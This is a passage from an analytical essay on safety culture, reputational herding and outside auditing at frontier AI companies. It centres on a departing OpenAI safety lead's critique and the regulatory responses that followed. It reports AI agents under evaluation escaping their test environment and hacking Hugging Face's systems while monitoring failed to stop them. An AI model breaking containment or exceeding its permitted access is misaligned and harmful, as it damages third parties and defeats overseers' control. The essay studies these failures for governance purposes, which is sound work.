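David Robinson, who left OpenAI a few weeks later, had been much closer to these decisions. He oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches, and in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to OpenAI's trial and error, as he calls its practice of releasing models and then fixing the faults that appear.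 He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of his essay. He had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a reactor meltdown. Staff were so busy rushing from one launch to the next that they rarely had time to consider major changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants.

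This supports Barkett and colleagues' account better than the reputational one. They list pressure to keep up production and false confidence from past success among the causes of drift, and Robinson describes both haste and a habit of expecting to fix problems later. His point about experience may also help explain why companies score so poorly on governance. Staff who have worked only in software may not know which methods the nuclear industry uses, whatever their motives.

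People who resign in protest are not typical of those who stay. A safety lead who chose practices because they were easy to defend would have less reason to leave and no reason to reveal that motive. Resigning publicly also separates a person from the company's later failures, but they would benefit little from that if evaluators forgave failures shared by the whole industry.

### After the agents escaped

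In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that the danger of false confidence is no longer hypothetical. According to 新智元, Robinson wrote that OpenAI's improved defences soon failed again. Monitoring software raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and it took two and a half hours for someone to end the training run by hand. He added that Anthropic had admitted that a configuration error had switched off its own guardrails.

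Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. If failing together softens blame, officials should have been more lenient with each company because the other was also in trouble, but there is little sign that they were. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the US consumer protection regulator was investigating both. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both. California sued only OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

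A second company's failure therefore seems to have widened the official response instead of excusing the first company. If two capable companies fail to contain their agents, an official could excuse them by concluding that containment is harder than anyone knew, much as the evaluator in Scharfstein and Stein's model concludes that two able managers had misleading information. But an official could also conclude that the whole industry has been careless, as Judge Learned Hand did about tugs without radios.

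The comparison is an imperfect test, because no one knows how officials would have treated OpenAI if Anthropic had reported nothing. The incidents also differed in severity, which may be why California sued only one company. In addition, regulators ask whether a company caused harm or misled its customers, while reputational herding depends on beliefs about a person's ability. A current or future employer might be more forgiving towards a safety lead whose counterpart at a rival had made the same mistake. There seems to be no public information about how the two companies judged the individuals involved.

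### New judges

Copying protects a safety lead only if the evaluator can't see what the lead knew. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. An organisation such as METR could use this access to compare a decision with the test results available at the time. In the Scharfstein–Stein example, B's reputation would then depend on B's signal, whether or not B followed it, so B would gain nothing by copying A. METR has already been willing to disagree with Anthropic, in its review of the mid-July models.

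The White House accord will add outside auditors to the people who judge safety leads. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may at first have little to compare a company with except the other five. A safety lead with an unusual but better method would then have more to explain than one who did what the others did, as in Zwiebel's model.

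At the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, Anthropic had committed to outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor doing such a review can confirm that a company ran a test but not that the test detects anything. None of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The auditors may not be very independent either. Karnofsky wrote in February that Anthropic could find it hard to recruit impartial reviewers, because many of its employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review it. He added that there were credible candidates and that a first outside review was under way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how outsiders should assess these companies, has contributors from METR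 and GovAI, which have also helped to shape or critique the frameworks. Commercial auditors would have fewer such ties but would depend on six large clients for their fees. They would also have their own reputations to protect. If they all used the same checklist and it missed a danger, each could point out that the others had missed it too.
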